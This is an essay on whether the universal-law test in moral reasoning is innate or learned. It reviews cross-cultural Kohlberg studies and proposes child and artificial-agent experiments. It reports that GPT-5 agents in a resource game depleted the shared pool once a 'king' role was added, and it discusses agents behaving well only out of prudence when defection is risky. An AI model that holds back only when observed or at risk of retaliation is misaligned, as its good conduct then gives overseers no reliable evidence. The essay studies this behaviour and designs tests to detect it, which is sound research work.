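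Sarma describes the training well, but the conclusion doesn't obviously follow for the trained model. A dog taught with biscuits to stop at kerbs needn't weigh biscuits against traffic at every road. Similarly, training by a score might produce a model that stops at certain limits without weighing them against the score. Sarma replies that a limit which gives way under enough pressure was only ever a strong preference. By that standard, the passenger who dodges her fare on a wet night never accepted the rule. Sarma accepts that humans exercise the capacity unevenly, and holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks it but never that a system has it. On that view, a machine's good behaviour could never count as evidence that it has the capacity.

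Sanwoolu asks only for the right conduct, so she doesn't need to settle this dispute, but her proposal does depend on that conduct continuing when circumstances change. In another version of Borah's game, one of the four agents is a king, who moves last and may take everything the others have left. Groups of GPT-4o agents still sustained the pool for all twelve rounds in every run. Groups of GPT-5 agents had also done so without a king, but they never did with one, and the pool lasted fewer than four rounds on average.

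## Evidence that would separate learned from built-in principles

GPT-5's agents would have seemed like reliable guardians of the pool to anyone who saw only the games without a king. Good conduct is weak evidence of its source unless different sources would lead to different conduct in that situation. An agent that seems to universalise may have had a universal-law test built in, learned it from its equals, or been taught it, or the agent may only be acting prudently.

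### What each explanation predicts

| | Age of onset | Variation with social experience | Unfamiliar cases | When defection is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innate test | Similar everywhere, once children can follow the story | Little | Works as soon as the child understands the facts | Same verdict, though conduct may slip |
| Test learned from peers | After much play with equals | Earlier in children who play more with equals | Good among possible partners, weaker for outsiders | Holds among equals, weaker towards people who can't object |
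| Test learned from teaching or text | After hearing or reading the argument | Follows what adults and texts say | Best where the case resembles the examples | Depends on whether the teaching made it binding |
| Prudence | When the child can foresee being caught | Follows how often cheats get caught | Extends to any case where cheating is risky | Disappears |

Age of onset is probably the least useful of these, because an innate ability can appear late and a learned one early. Safe defection is good at exposing prudence but doesn't distinguish the other three very well. Variation with experience best separates an innate test from a learned one.

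A principle gained through what Kant calls original acquisition would look almost exactly like an innate one, because nearly any life among other people would trigger it. Only a child with nobody to make promises to might lack the principle, and raising a child that way would be unethical. Researchers can, however, train artificial agents under those conditions.

### Kohlberg's dilemmas around the world

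Most of the evidence about variation comes from Kohlberg's interviews. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. *The Moral Development of the Child* (Ma, 2013) reports that he concluded the stages were universal up to about the fourth, which is upholding law and social order. Reasoning at the fifth stage, or on the way to it, was "extremely rare in all populations", though about two thirds of the groups that included adults showed some. In 2007, John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries. *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* reports that they also found evidence that the first four stages may be universal.

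Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, say that principled reasoning occurs to some degree in all complex societies with elaborate school systems, such as India, Japan and Taiwan. This pattern could mean that the principles are taught, since an innate universal-law test shouldn't depend on schooling. But it could also reflect how Kohlberg's interviewers scored answers, because they credited only principles that people put into words, and schools train people to do that.

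The reviews may also have missed universalising at a lower stage. Snarey and Samuelson list avoiding a "socially disruptive precedent" among the stage 4 reasons for being moral. Someone who says that Heinz mustn't steal the drug because shops couldn't survive if every desperate husband did so might score at that stage. Universalising could then be nearly as widespread as stage 4 reasoning without showing up as a universal principle. It is hard to tell from a short answer whether someone is universalising, though, because they may only be afraid that other husbands really will copy Heinz.

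### Twelve men in Kokwet

Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981), in *Social Roles and Moral Reasoning*, took Kohlberg's dilemmas to Kokwet, a Kipsigis farming community of 54 households in western Kenya. They interviewed six men whom neighbours often asked to settle disputes, and six others of similar age, schooling, religion and wealth. None of the twelve reasoned at stage 5 or 6. Most answers were at stages 2 and 3, and only four men used any stage 4 reasoning. The leaders scored somewhat higher than the others, so the interviews measured something related to what their neighbours valued.

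The missing stages may reflect how people in Kokwet settle disputes, such as one in which two grown sons had beaten their father because he wouldn't share his land. Only public opinion enforces a settlement there, so the aim is to restore peace between the parties rather than to uphold an abstract principle of justice. Edwards had argued that Kohlberg's upper stages correspond to the ways complex societies resolve conflicts. So the men of Kokwet may have been able to universalise but seen little use in doing so when an interviewer asked them to judge a dispute.

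Answers can also be hard to score across cultures. When a Kipsigis man says that a father must educate his son, he means that the father must pay the school fees. A scorer who didn't know this could take the statement as a general remark about guiding children and score it differently. Harkness and her colleagues explained such phrases to their scorers, but other teams may not have. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* reports that several studies in Chinese societies collected many answers that didn't fit the standard scoring at all.

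Critics called the scheme ethnocentric because Kohlberg had derived it from interviews with American males. Snarey and Samuelson largely accept this criticism for the top of the scale, since research outside the West has found genuine ethical principles that the scoring manual omits. A low score can therefore mean either that someone has no principle or that the manual doesn't list theirs. Edwards (1985) asks the more basic question of whether any part of people's moral talk can be taken out of its cultural context and compared.

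### Newer comparisons

More recent research has mostly asked what people count as moral. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, describe studies in which Indians and Brazilians treated as universal some rules that Americans regarded as conventions or personal choices. So the rules people extend to everyone vary with culture. People might still use the same procedure of asking what would happen if everyone did something, because someone who believes that a food pollutes the soul will expect a different result from everyone eating it than someone who doesn't.

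Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021), in *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, found three factors behind the ratings of 25 university-educated adults in Tehran: whether an act broke a norm, whether the person intended it, and how much emotion it aroused. An American study had found similar factors. But none of the rating scales covered what would happen if everyone acted that way.

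A survey of 157 Peruvian students, *Moral judgement among university students in Ica*, puts 11.95% at the social-contract stage and 3.8% at universal principles. The 3.8% is higher than the zero in Kohlberg's twenty-year study, but the survey used a questionnaire, which may credit people for principles they would not state in an interview. Several of the percentages also don't match whole numbers of students, so they may be average shares of answers rather than counts of people.

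*Worker equality and adult development* (Snarey and Lydens, 1990) is more useful for assessing Piaget's idea about equality. Moral development was associated with education, occupation and class among Israeli city workers and North American workers, but not among workers on kibbutzim, the Israeli collective communities. We would expect this pattern if gaps in power hold back some people's moral reasoning. But kibbutzim differ from cities in many other ways, and the scores measured Kohlberg's stages, not universalising.

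Even if moral reasoning developed the same way in every culture, that wouldn't settle whether its principles are innate. Science News' *Morality Play* reports that Charles Helwig found remarkably little cultural variation in how children's moral reasoning develops, but that he doesn't assume a biological cause. Parents everywhere punish their children, and children can judge whether the punishment was fair, so shared experience could also explain the similarity.

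### Following the same children

To find out whether experience with peers comes before universalising, researchers would have to start with children who don't universalise yet. Since four-year-olds may already do so, the study should recruit children at about three and visit them every six months until they are eight. It should include several kinds of society. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* recommends, at a minimum, studying Western countries alongside several non-Western and non-industrialised ones that don't share a common philosophical background.

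At each visit the researchers would measure four things:

1. how many hours a week the child spends with children of about her own age, and whether they settle quarrels themselves or an adult or older child decides;
2. how often anyone says something like "What if everybody did that?" to her, which a small recorder worn for a few days could capture;
3. her language, her memory and her ability to imagine things that aren't so;
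4. her verdicts on threshold stories she hasn't heard before.

Researchers should write four versions of each story, varying how many others want the thing and whether it can run out. A child who universalises should object to Jimmy taking a rock when many children want one and the path could disappear, but not when the supply of rocks is endless. A child who has only inferred a rule from the others' restraint should object in both cases. In some stories, the person should gain nothing from that restraint, like John with his tour boat, so that dislike of free riders can't explain the answers. Researchers should also ask the children whether there is a rule against the act. Levine and colleagues asked adults this about the hook and found that the answers didn't predict their moral judgments.

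The study would have to be large. Researchers would need about 230 children at each age to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Jimmy's two stories. To show that children with many playmates universalise while children with few do not, they would need roughly 400 children in each group. Giving every child several stories at each visit would reduce these numbers.

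The child gives up nothing when she judges Jimmy, so she should also have a chance to take something herself. She could be left alone with a bowl of stickers meant for a class she will never meet. She would know that the bowl holds a few more stickers than the class needs and that every child who visits it likes stickers. Nobody should mention what would happen if all the visitors took extra, because the experiment tests whether she works that out herself.

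Even if children with more playmates universalise earlier, the playmates may not be the cause, because talkative children probably make friends more easily and also follow stories better. Researchers could randomly assign nursery classes to one of three programmes for several months. In the first, the children share scarce toys and make their own rules. In the second, an adult makes fair rules for the same toys and explains them by asking "What if everybody did that?" In the third, there are enough toys that nobody needs a rule. Someone who doesn't know which programme a child attended then tests her on stories about things other than toys.

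The children who made their own rules should do best if children learn the test from peers, and those who heard the question should do best if they learn it from adults. Similar results in all three classes could mean that the test is innate, or that the programme was too short to add much to three years of ordinary life.

### A population that has never read anything

Artificial agents allow a cleaner start because researchers can know exactly what they were given. The agents would begin as neural networks with random settings and no exposure to human text. Each would learn only from its own payoffs, without Kant-Q's table of common actions or any reward for other agents' success. They would live in many small worlds with lakes, wells and bridges that survive light use and fail under heavy use. The amount of use these could survive would differ between worlds, and the agents would have to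 discover it.

The researchers would train four kinds of population. In half of the populations, all the agents are equally strong, and in the other half, some agents can safely take what others have gathered. Within each half, agents in some populations regularly swap roles, such as living upstream or downstream on a river, while agents in the others keep the same roles for life. Agents that grow up together influence one another, so the researchers should treat each population as a single observation. Twenty populations of each kind would give them 80 observations.

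The agents would stop learning before the tests, because otherwise they might learn the answers from the test payoffs. The tests would be threshold problems with a structure the agents hadn't met. For example, if the training worlds all failed when too many agents took something, a test world could fail when too few did their share of a job. In another test world, taking turns could be the only plan that works for everyone.

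The story of John's hook has to be adapted for agents that can't read. Suppose a lake can survive seven heavy fishers, and the tested agent shares it with nine others. In one version, the nine are visibly short of fish but hold back every round because the researchers control them. In the other, none of the nine is short. Heavy fishing by the tested agent does no harm in either version, but a universaliser should hold back more when the nine are short. An agent that expected them all to start fishing heavily would have no reason to hold back. Repeating the test with a lake that never runs out would show whether the agent was reacting only to the others' need.

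The agents would also meet partners who can't retaliate, won't see them again and can't tell anyone what happened. Researchers must first check that an agent expects no retaliation, because an agent that hasn't noticed it is safe may behave well out of prudence. They should then vary whether the act would do harm if everyone did it. A prudent agent that knows it is safe will do the act in both cases. An agent with a fixed habit of restraint will hold back in both, and a universaliser will hold back only where the act would do harm if everyone did it.

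Two further tests would show how firmly the agent holds the principle. Researchers could let it resume learning among partners who can't retaliate, and record how soon its restraint disappears. They could also take an agent from a population of equals and make it permanently stronger than the rest, a change that Piaget couldn't observe in his marble players.

If universalising appeared only among equals who swap roles, that would strongly support a version of Piaget's theory, at least for these agents. If it appeared in all four kinds of population, the cause might be something about the networks or simply having company. Researchers could test this by training other agents in the same worlds with scripted companions that never respond to them. If universalising appeared nowhere, it might still be learnable with language or parents, which these agents wouldn't have.

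### Hints and copies

GovSim's added sentence gave agents two hints at once, the safe number and the thought of everyone acting. Experiments with language models should give these hints separately, and give some agents neither. No such experiment could show that a language model discovered the universal-law test by itself, because its training data already includes people's arguments.

In populations without text, the design can still give agents hints, such as a signal when their actions match or a shared random number generator. The choice of worlds can also be a hint. If researchers try fifty worlds and report the one where the agents universalise, they have selected for the principle themselves, much as a designer does by choosing rewards. They should publish the list of worlds and the scoring rules before training begins. They should also build a universalising rule into one extra population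 to check that the tests can detect it.

Experiments should control separately for similarity between agents, because an agent among copies of itself could learn to cooperate just by noticing that their choices match its own. Some populations should consist of copies, others of agents with the same design but separate training, and others of agents with different designs. The agent should be tested with partners whose moves are independent of its own, after enough rounds with them to learn this. If it cooperates only with partners whose choices follow its own, it has learned about correlation.

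### The same verdict for different reasons

The leaders of Kokwet reasoned differently from the other men, but the two groups reached almost the same verdicts. Four men in each group thought it right to steal a drug for a dying wife, and two thought it wrong. All twelve thought that stealing from a shop was worse than tricking a trusting old man out of the same amount. Someone who recorded only their verdicts would have concluded that the groups thought alike.

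Moral theories overlap in a similar way. As Le Pargneux explains, Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian, consequentialist and contractualist ethics support the same principles. If he was right, we couldn't tell from an ideal reasoner's verdicts which of these theories it was using. It may be even harder to tell with ordinary people. According to one theory Le Pargneux reviews, they use rules and other shortcuts to approximate what they would have agreed to after a long negotiation, because negotiating everything would take too much time.

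More tests can rule out more rival explanations, but some principle that nobody has thought of will always fit the results too. With artificial agents, researchers could also search the network for a quantity that tracks what would happen if everyone acted the same way, then change that quantity and see whether the agent's choice changes. This would be much better evidence that the agent uses the procedure. It would be weaker evidence that the agent accepts the procedure as binding, because a network could give the imagined outcome great weight and still let a large enough payoff outweigh it.

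None of these experiments could show that the principle is valid, just as watching a boy learn to add can't show that the sum is right. Suppose that 60 of the 80 populations came to universalise, while in the other 20 the strong lived off the weak. The researchers would have learned which conditions produce each kind of agent, but not whether the strong agents were doing anything wrong, however many populations turned out that way.
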